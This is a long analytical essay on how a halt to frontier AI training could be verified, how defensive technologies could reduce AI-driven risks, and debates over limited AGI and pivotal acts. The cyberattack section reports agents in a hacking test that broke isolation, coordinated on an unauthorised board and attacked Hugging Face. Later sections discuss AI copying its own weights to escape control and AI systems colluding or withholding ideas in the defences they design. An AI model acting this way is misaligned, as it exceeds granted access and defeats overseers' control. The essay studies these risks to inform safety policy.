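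Satellites can already find large computing sites, but they may miss one with 1,000 chips, which could complete a banned training run in 12 days. To find smaller sites, governments would have to rely more on sales records, informers and interviews with people such as cooling technicians. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. They add that inspectors who tracked every new chip would need to do this search only once in each country, when it joined the agreement.

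### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can count chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras with existing technology. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, an inspector who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of noticing.

But a correct serial number does not prove a chip is real. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and used non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly pretended to work for the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment runs and confirming the identity of everyone who guides the inspectors.

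Video calls would be cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI. Another option is to choose chips at random and ask their owner to return them at short notice. An owner who has resold them cannot comply. Nobody yet uses this method for export controls, though Avellar and Grunewald think it could be ready in about a year.

Inspection on the scale MIRI proposes would be demanding, but it has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar agency for AI, which would receive reports directly from the chips.

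### Chips that report their location

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

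Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the method depends on how well the hardware protects the key. The method also provides no information while a chip is in a warehouse or in transit. Avellar and Grunewald still rate it highly effective for export controls and think companies could introduce it in about a year, using security features that leading chips already have.

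A treaty between major powers would need stronger protection because its inspectors would face national intelligence agencies. The MIRI team relies on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that chips able to resist attacks by these agencies would take two to five years to develop. Replacing old chips might take another four years. The team thinks adding protection to existing chips could take only one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Owners could refuse a software update, so chips already sold might never get these features unless inspectors could reach them.

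### Proving what a computer did

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to distinguish training from permitted uses. The most common of these would be inference, which means running a trained AI. The operator could show inspectors its code, but companies and governments would not want rivals to see their code, data or finished models.

One approach is to account for each chip's time. The operator declares every job, and inspectors check whether the unexplained time is enough for a banned run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out a banned run. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6%. Small measurement errors could therefore conceal a violation at a large site.

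To check the declarations, inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs and compare the results. They would need a computer that both sides trusted to run the code without leaking it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order," and no such computer exists.

Measuring electricity use is less intrusive than copying code. Training, inference and other work draw power in different patterns, which a sensor outside the chip can record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea with measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden within a declared inference service, which is the deception inspectors would have to catch. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to be difficult to use against a government that disguises its power use, but think temporary access to the code would help.

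Inspectors could also record data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could use these records to check an operator's account of a job, though the records alone would not show that the job was legal.

It may be easier to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only small amounts of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. Companies could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, one group could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit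 on its own in about three months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to interrupt long jobs.

The most private method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can run a program and sign a statement about it while keeping the contents secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a limit or did not use a prohibited dataset. Nvidia's H100 already has one, but the technology needs more research before a regulator could rely on it. Existing versions may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government.

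A related proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job or block connections to other chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

They conclude that most verification methods still need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. If governments agreed to a halt tomorrow, they could begin with inspectors and cameras and switch off any chips they could not monitor. Better technology would let them use more of those chips, with fewer foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings. Governments would then give up less under an agreement, which would probably make it easier to reach.

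### Better algorithms

A fixed limit becomes less effective as people find better ways to train AI. The MIRI team cites evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips two years to train today would take them eight months next year and less than a month in three years. To keep the training time at two years, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one over those three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor single chips, and eventually home computers.

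Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

The MIRI team would therefore restrict research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The team thinks this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that controlling computing alone would still allow progress in data and algorithms.

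Limits on research are probably the hardest part of the draft agreement to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can have an idea without using any detectable equipment. Testing the idea usually takes computing power, which inspectors have some chance of noticing, although tests can be small. If governments would not accept limits on research, the rest of the agreement might still gain several years, but it would become less reliable each year.

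Limits on training also do little about dangerous systems that already exist. If existing AI could do much of the work of developing better AI, inspectors would have to monitor what people used it for as well as what they trained. In August 2025, the MIRI team wrote that such monitoring did not seem necessary. Less than a year later, automated AI research was the main concern of a public letter from people at the leading AI companies.

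### Who would control the controls?

The draft would concentrate chips in known places, track researchers and allow switches that disable chips remotely. An authoritarian government could also use these tools to cut off its critics' computers or identify people working on forbidden subjects. Hackers who took control of the switches could shut down ordinary services.

The MIRI team replies that an unrestricted race is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence might gain unlimited power. To limit abuse, it suggests international oversight and narrowly defined powers. Monitoring large data centres is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computer. But if better algorithms made small computers dangerous, enforcement would require monitoring those too, so failing to limit research would also make abuse more likely.

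A halt might also be hard to end. Under the draft, the United States and China would have to agree before permanently raising a limit, so either could keep the restrictions in place. A country could leave the agreement, but the others might treat that as the start of a race. A halt that permanently ended technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Verification also cannot stop a country that breaks the rules openly. A country with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit within hours of expelling inspectors. The limit is deliberately far below what the team considers dangerous, so this would not produce a superintelligence immediately. If superintelligence took a thousand times as much computing as the limit allows, the same chips would need about four months, which would give other countries some time to respond. Destroying all AI chips and dismantling the industry that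 makes them could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

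The letter argues that the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. That option resembles MIRI's "off switch", although many of the signatories work for companies that MIRI wants to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the companies' position to competition, in which a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind.

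A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September went further, calling on the companies to negotiate a shared limit on their pace immediately and to let third parties verify it. Such a deal could start sooner than a treaty, but it would not bind companies or governments that refused to join.

### American law and Chinese participation

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and these rules offer a way to test verification before a treaty exists, but they have large gaps. Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for chips that a distributor resells unless they know the buyer plans to divert them. Most foreign data centres do not have to keep an inventory for American inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want independent auditors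 to do much of the checking, but the government has no system for accrediting them.

Export law can also slow American companies directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that the US government can hold back products at home, but export controls do not help it find out what a Chinese laboratory is training.

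A treaty limiting AI development would need China to take part. The MIRI team proposes starting with small steps, such as sharing the number of large data centres and testing inspection methods together, before negotiating a ban. Export controls may make this harder, because China could see location checks as a way to keep it behind. However, Todd argues in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that China has more reason to accept a slowdown because it is behind in the race. A treaty would also require the United States to accept Chinese inspectors in its own data centres, which American export law does not require.

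### What the extra time would be for

Verification would mainly provide extra time, and the value of that time depends partly on how well the agreement works. If secret projects kept the yearly risk as high during a five-year pause as after it, the pause would be worthwhile only if it shortened the period of risk that follows by more than five years.

Todd thinks a one-year delay would help most just as AI begins to speed up its own development. He expects that the resulting burst of progress might take only three to twelve months without a slowdown, and he would prefer to spread it over ten years. Governments could not arrange a slowdown at the last minute if the tools to enforce it took two to five years to build.

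Under MIRI's draft, the halt would continue until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Officials might find this difficult to judge. Soares has suggested using the time to pursue whole brain emulation or human enhancement instead, partly because officials could more easily tell whether these had succeeded. But the draft would allow restrictions on research into connectomes and brain-inspired AI if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The parties would then face Benson-Tilsen's question of whether anyone can pursue emulation without helping to build the AI they had agreed to stop.

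## Could defensive technologies make the period less dangerous?

Defensive technologies would reduce the harm that a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, could do, whereas limits on AI development are meant to keep people from building such a system. These technologies could lower the risk in every year of the acute risk period, though they would not end it. In the first section's example, halving a yearly risk of 3% cut the ten-year risk from 26% to 14%.

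### Vulnerable worlds

How much defence can achieve depends partly on what people have yet to invent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

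Bostrom imagines that people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any angry student could then destroy a city, and no government could confiscate all the materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when a protective technology makes it affordable to stop the weapon from causing unacceptable damage.

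Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls cheap, simple instructions that could cause a catastrophe "recipes for ruin". The basic case for defensive technology rests on his point that the same recipe can be ruinous in one setting and manageable in another. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a disease may do little harm to people who are already immune. But Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns that some recipes may be "dominant", meaning that hardly any defence would work against them. If someone found a cheap way to create a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible, but thinks self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings could be a real dominant recipe.

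### Defence without a central protector

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing, supported by surveillance, and much stronger global governance. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed an alternative he calls d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He first described it in an essay responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023).

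Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants people to build technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to central authorities. Favouring defenders is differential technological development. He adds the condition about central authorities because they may themselves be the danger. A government that uses mass surveillance to protect people could become a permanent dictatorship. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, adds that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. He would rather help potential victims defend themselves than try to track down every potential attacker.

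Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario that Buterin was answering, thinks this depends on the threat. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because protecting everyone with body armour would not be feasible. Kokotajlo (2025) argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy.

Defensive technologies also need funding. Nielsen observed in 2023 that neither Bostrom nor Buterin had explained how to make markets supply enough of them. Buterin has since suggested that owners of computers and laboratory equipment should be liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He also wants decentralised ways to fund open vaccines and other protective tools that are hard to turn into a business, so that no central planner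 decides which projects get money.

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Defences against the first two are the most developed.

### Interrupting an engineered pandemic

To cause a pandemic, an attacker would have to design or choose a pathogen, obtain its genetic material, make it and release it. The disease would then have to spread widely, preferably before anyone noticed, and faster than the medical response could contain it. Defenders can intervene at most of these steps.

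Defenders do not have to predict which pathogen an attacker will choose. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* attributes more than 95% of biological risk to attacks that target humans, and any pathogen used in such an attack has to enter human bodies. *The four pillars*, an earlier post by the same author, bases a defence plan on this fact. The plan comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. In its interview with him, 80,000 Hours reports that the team expects its own plan to reduce the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

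**DNA-synthesis screening** would stop an attack earliest. Companies that sell custom DNA can compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. Many already do this, but an attacker could order from one that does not. Laboratories can also buy machines to make their own DNA, so Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service instead.

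AI could weaken screening by redesigning a pathogen so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. *The four pillars* argues that defenders should have the advantage in the long run, because recognising a dangerous sequence ought to be easier than inventing one. This is plausible but unproven, and the advantage helps only if the companies that sell DNA use the better screening tools. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing catastrophic bioterrorism* reports that exercises with senior leaders from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe have highlighted gaps in the global governance of biological research.

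**Sequencing wastewater** would reveal an outbreak that nobody had noticed. Ordinary PCR tests look for known sequences, so they miss a new virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and a computer can flag any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This matters most for a disease that spreads for a long time before people become ill. HIV circulated for decades before doctors discovered it, and an airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before it was discovered.

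The plan's target is to detect any new pathogen before it has infected more than about 0.1% of the world's population. If infections doubled every three days, the pathogen would spread from 0.1% of people to everyone in about ten doublings, or 30 days. *The four pillars* estimates that a basic programme would cost less than $100 million a year and could be running by the end of 2027, but so far there are only early pilots.

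**Protective masks** would be distributed during those 30 days to the workers who keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stays at home. In the United States, that means between 12 and 45 million workers. The preferred type is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. A typical one has a protection factor of about 100, meaning it removes about 99% of incoming particles. It costs $20 to $80, works for six months without new filters and lasts at least ten years in storage.

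*The four pillars* puts the cost of 30 million respirators at less than $500 million, or under $17 each. That budget depends on prices falling. At $50 each, the same stockpile would cost $1.5 billion, which is still much less than a pandemic would cost.

If the masks also filter the air people breathe out, two people who both wear one get 10,000-fold protection (100 × 100). A whole population would get much less. Suppose 10% of people never wear a mask and everyone mixes evenly. An infected person without a mask would still infect about a tenth as many people as before, since a tenth of the people they meet are also unmasked, and the disease could keep spreading among them. That tenfold reduction would not be enough to stop a disease as contagious as measles, in which each case causes around 15 more when nobody is immune.

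Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear masks properly if infection means almost certain death. COVID-19 killed millions, but he thinks it didn't frighten people enough to make them do whatever was necessary, and that there were also too few good masks. His argument is reasonable for an obviously lethal disease but weaker for one whose worst symptoms appear years later, because until then a warning from a sequencing laboratory might be the only sign of danger.

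**Cleaner indoor air** would protect people without requiring them to do anything. Filters remove particles, ventilation replaces stale air, and ultraviolet lamps destroy microbes. Far-ultraviolet light is especially promising because it barely penetrates skin, so lamps could run while people are in the room. Buterin guesses that better air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Few buildings have such lamps, and fitting them widely would take years, so the plan also includes emergency measures, such as filling rooms with the vapour of triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that kills microbes and seems safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, though *The four pillars* calls for more studies of its effectiveness and safety.

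Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, would be the hardest threat for the plan to handle. Immune systems might not recognise them, and they could persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie estimates a 10% to 80% chance that their release would be catastrophic. Because the infection would come from the environment, people outdoors would have only the hundredfold protection of their own masks, and they would need clean rooms to eat and sleep in. The planners want to know whether a randomly chosen group could convert a building within two weeks to remove at least 99.9% of outside pathogens. They would spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the problem, but nobody has yet shown that such a conversion is possible.

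**Rapid vaccines** would come last. An mRNA vaccine gives cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. Researchers can design one soon after they know the virus's sequence, but testing and manufacturing take much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the genome. At that pace, with a 30-day warning, masks and clean air would have to protect people for most of a year. Buterin imagines that by 2042 any modern medical facility could make a new vaccine from published instructions within weeks. Vaccines may also be the easiest of these defences for a skilled attacker to defeat, because they depend on the details of the pathogen.

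### Interrupting a large cyberattack

A cyberattack usually starts with a software flaw or a stolen password. The attacker uses it to enter one computer, then moves to others until they reach something valuable, such as a power grid, a bank or the files of an AI model. AI could find flaws faster and attack many targets at once.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents demonstrated part of this when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

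The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's own discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI was slow to recognise the attackers even though it had the best access to them. Better software at Hugging Face might have stopped the break-in, but OpenAI also needed to isolate its own agents more strongly and monitor them more closely.

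**Automated flaw-finding** uses AI to search programs for mistakes and propose repairs. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, including one that had survived 27 years of human review. The method can therefore work on software that experts have already examined, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually. If everyone has an excellent tool for finding flaws, developers can run it before they release a program, and attackers will find nothing left. The danger comes before then, while an attacker has a better tool than the developers or old programs are still in use. A fix doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs it, and some industrial equipment goes years without updates. Buterin supports his optimism with a chart of falling error rates in carefully written software,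 but it is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled it. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic.

**Mathematically verifying software** removes whole classes of flaws. Engineers write an exact description of what a program must and must not do, then prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input. A computer checks the proof. Ordinary testing covers only some inputs. Verification is slow and expensive, so engineers mostly use it for small, critical components. Cryptocurrency developers use it because one mistake can lose a lot of money.

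A proof shows only that software matches its description, and people often find it hard to describe exactly what they want. Buterin thinks this matters less for the most critical systems, where a simple rule such as "no outsider may take control" covers most of the danger. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as intended, so he wants chips that buyers can inspect. He expects AI to make verification much easier. If it doesn't, most software will remain unverified, and engineers will have to rely on sandboxing, which web browsers already use to confine a program so that a flaw in it does little damage.

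**Protecting model files** is especially important because many other safety measures depend on it. The files contain the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and an AI that copied its own weights to another computer could escape its developer's control. Theft would also undermine a pause, because a group that stole a leading model would not need to train one.

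Companies can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how many people and machines can read them, keeping them encrypted, and restricting how fast data can leave the building. Restricting the transfer speed works because the files are large. If a model takes up one terabyte, copying it out at 100 megabytes a second takes less than three hours. At one megabyte a second, it takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. But a model that serves millions of customers has to send out a lot of data, so its developer cannot set the limit very low.

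Todd thinks security at the leading AI companies is relatively weak and probably cannot yet keep out a determined government. He thinks better security would still reduce the number of groups able to steal a model and make theft take longer. This would help most in the first months after a dangerous ability appears, while defenders are using the new model to repair their own systems.

### How several defences combine

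Buterin multiplies the effects of different defences against disease. He guesses that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a general boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. If each case would otherwise cause 15 more, it would then cause only 0.83, and the disease would die out. If the tests failed to recognise the disease, the other two defences would cut transmission only by a factor of 6. Each case would then cause 2.5 more, and the epidemic would grow.

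The same multiplication applies to a single attack that has to get past several barriers. Suppose each barrier has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that three barriers all fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But one event might disable them all, such as a hacker taking control of the system that coordinates them. If the chance of a shared failure is c and there are n barriers, the attack succeeds with probability

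c + (1 − c) × 0.3ⁿ

| Barriers | No shared failure | 5% chance of shared failure | 10% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6% | 11% |

If the chance of a shared failure is 10%, adding a fourth barrier lowers the risk by less than two percentage points, while halving that chance lowers it by almost five. Once there are a few decent barriers, making them more independent therefore helps more than adding others.

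Buterin names three conditions that amount to avoiding shared failures. The hostile AI must not control the people and machines responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every region's defences at once, and must not have so much influence over public opinion that nobody tries to defend themselves. To help meet the third condition, he wants people's own devices to run AI assistants that warn them about manipulation.

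AI itself could cause the most serious shared failure. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski objects that in a world like the scenario's, the best AI systems would design all the defences and would work together. They could leave out whatever would stop them, or build it badly. Even if many companies made AI systems, their methods and data would be similar, so the systems might share hidden faults.

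Tom Davidson suggested that developers could ask human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence that it was withholding ideas. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because people would disagree about which omissions were suspicious. Simple defences such as respirators have an advantage because they can be stockpiled before the AI is built, so they don't depend on its honesty.

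### Could a far more capable AI go around them?

A superintelligence would not have to use the routes that people had blocked. Nielsen points out that people did not need superhuman intelligence to discover the routes to catastrophe they can now describe in detail, so a list of those routes cannot show what a superhuman attacker would do. Demski makes the same objection to Buterin's whole approach, which addresses biological weapons, hacking and persuasion separately.

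Buterin replies that defenders will have advanced AI too. He argues that if AI can cover much of the Earth with factories by 2030, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the second most powerful AI could surely install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. This requires the second AI to be on humanity's side and not too far behind the first. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive, and expects companies that make the effort to align their systems to fall more than three months behind. Davidson thinks six months would matter less, because building things in the physical world takes years for everyone.

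The case for defence is stronger against less capable attackers. A terrorist with a stolen model, or an AI only somewhat better than human experts, would probably use known methods of attack. Defences could also deter such an AI from trying. Buterin argues that an AI that already has a powerful position would be unlikely to risk it on an attack that might partly fail. Snyder-Beattie calls this "deterrence by denial". Deterrence would work less well on an AI that expected its developers to shut it down anyway, since it would have little to lose.

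The value of defensive technologies depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose the yearly risk is 3%, and defences can halve the part that comes from human misuse and early AI systems but do nothing about superintelligence. If that part is one percentage point, the yearly risk falls to 2.5% and the ten-year total falls from 26% to 22%. If it is two points, the ten-year total falls to 18%. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, defences should help mainly by giving people more time to solve alignment.

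Buterin estimates that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop about five years later, so limits on large computers can only work temporarily. People would have to use that time to build defences that would still work afterwards.

Defensive technologies also face a political obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defences early enough, even when they could. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots before the first cases appeared. The respirator stockpile is a good test of his pessimism because it needs no new science and would cost a rich country very little.

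### When defensive research helps attackers

Developing some defences produces almost no knowledge that would help an attacker. Respirators and air filters work the same way against natural diseases and biological weapons, and their makers do not have to study dangerous pathogens. Other defensive research produces knowledge that people can use for harm. Snyder-Beattie describes a large Soviet institute where most of the staff studied plague believing they were helping to prevent it, while a small inner group used their results to develop weapons. Vaccine researchers preparing for engineered diseases face a similar problem, since they may have to work out which changes would make a disease worse.

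Tools that find software flaws are the most evenly balanced between defense and attack, because the search is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Their effect depends on who gets them first and how quickly software owners install fixes. A company could give a new tool to the developers of critical software some months before anyone else, but it would have to keep the underlying model from being stolen in the meantime.

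This creates a tension within d/acc. Buterin wants advanced AI to be widely available so that no single actor gets far ahead, though he does not support speeding up the most advanced systems. Todd also fears a single dominant project, but warns that releasing every model openly would eventually let anyone make advanced biological weapons. Wide access is safest for tools that mainly help defenders, such as programs that check proofs, and most dangerous for general models that can also design attacks.

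Stockpiling masks could make a biological attack more likely if a government did it secretly and only for its own citizens. Snyder-Beattie agrees that fear of infecting one's own population is a strong reason not to use a contagious weapon, and such a government would have less to fear. This is a reason to build stockpiles openly and to help other countries build theirs.

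## Could limited AI systems build the protective technologies?

Without AI, people would probably need years or decades to develop brain emulation, tamper-resistant AI chips or a way to make vaccines within weeks. AI might do much of that work faster. In 2017, MIRI expected a project to end the acute risk period by giving a limited artificial general intelligence (AGI) a few decisive engineering tasks. A more modest proposal is to use AI much like today's for forecasting, negotiation and defensive research. Under either plan, an AI capable enough to help may also be dangerous enough to need alignment, which nobody yet knows how to achieve.

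### MIRI's limited AGI

MIRI thought the first developer of AGI could be anyone from a small start-up to a large international collaboration, and it did not try to predict which. Whoever built it, MIRI wanted the system to have only the capabilities its tasks required.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a limited AI system that would follow a series of human orders, each of which it could complete with limited effort, whereas an autonomous AGI would pursue its own long-term goals. A task-directed AGI could ask its users to clarify ambiguous orders. Its developers would also have less to specify. For example, they would have to explain what counts as curing cancer safely, but not everything that people value. Arbital still suggests that this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult."

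In the comments on that page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the restriction is worthwhile. He argues that if people had to make every medium-term and long-term decision, they would soon slow the system down, especially once they needed advice from other AI systems to decide. He would let the AI predict most of their instructions and consult them only occasionally, and he expects its wrong predictions to be mostly harmless. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, is that even a correct prediction could be fatal, because people might mistakenly approve a plan that killed them.

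Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that minimal capabilities were meant to accompany thorough alignment work, not replace it. A reader then asked whether developers who had left one safety problem unsolved could run the system only at ability levels where they expected no trouble. Bensinger thought a project that relied heavily on this would be in a very bad position, because a good plan has to fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended. He was more hopeful about a system that never searches for solutions to problems people don't want solved than about one that searches but lacks the computing power to succeed.

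Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Limited AGI* that narrow limits are hard to impose, since an AI can often derive a specific ability from more general ones. More knowledge and power would also help with almost any task, so a system would have a reason to acquire them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had only a hacking test to complete. Nobody had designed them to MIRI's standard, but they illustrate how a limited task can lead an AI to do things its developers never intended.

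MIRI's standard required developers to explain what all of the system's advanced computation was for, and to change the system only in ways that kept it understandable. Nobody can do this for today's large language models. MIRI also expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after they were built without delays of several years, so a company could not build the most capable system possible and add these properties later.

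### Which task would be enough?

A pivotal act is an action that ends the acute risk period, and people usually imagine using an advanced AI to carry it out. Arbital uses the term a little more broadly, to include events that greatly improve humanity's chances without settling the outcome. Its main example is an AGI that creates emulated researchers. Fifty of them, running at 10,000 times human speed, would together do half a million years of work in one year.

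Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a catastrophic one. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising the chance of drawing one from 50% to 51% would be very desirable but not pivotal. The definition of "pivotal" is strict to stop people from presenting any useful project as a way to save the world. Arbital lists an expensive and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points as an insignificant event, so today's embryo selection would probably not count as pivotal.

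Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (the chips developers use to train AI). In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, he says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. He expects that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, so an act that stopped only the nearest competitor would achieve little.

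MIRI staff have advised leading developers to choose the pivotal act that is easiest to align. That depends on how dangerous the AI's thinking has to be, so it may not be the act with the least dramatic effects. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky wanted a project to aim for the least dangerous thinking that would stop the next project from destroying the world. An AI that could persuade every government to halt AI development, for example, would be extremely good at manipulating people, even though the act might sound gentle. Designing a brain scanner might require much less knowledge of how people think. Arbital describes a type of limited AGI, the "behaviorist genie", that would be good at engineering but would not model human minds in any detail.

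One critic objected to giving AI companies this advice at all. Carrying out a pivotal act would take exceptionally good judgement, and the critic thought that researchers who advance AI capabilities had already shown poor judgement.

### Critch's objection to acting alone

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) objects to plans in which one AI company uses AGI to shut down all the others by force. The company might hack its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run media campaigns against them or threaten them. Critch argues that such a plan causes harm long before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions stop trusting it. As the team grows, its members start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Competitors hear about the plan from former employees, fear an attack and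 take more risks to finish first. If the company does build a powerful system, its staff feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

The precautions Yudkowsky wanted could add to this fear. In 2017 he expected a period of at least a year in which an AGI was not yet safe enough for its task but could destroy the world if someone removed its safeguards. A leak during that period might be fatal, so the project would need secrecy, security strong enough to resist governments and a long lead over its competitors. These precautions against theft are sensible, but a secretive group with a long lead and a plan to stop everyone else would look like a threat to its rivals.

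Critch agrees that one safe AGI would not protect the world from unsafe ones built later, but he denies that the first company to build AGI would have to stop the unsafe ones itself. He thinks the company would probably develop other surprising abilities before AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders to win their support for regulation. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy the hardware of an out-of-control AI in an emergency, as long as AI companies don't plan this themselves.

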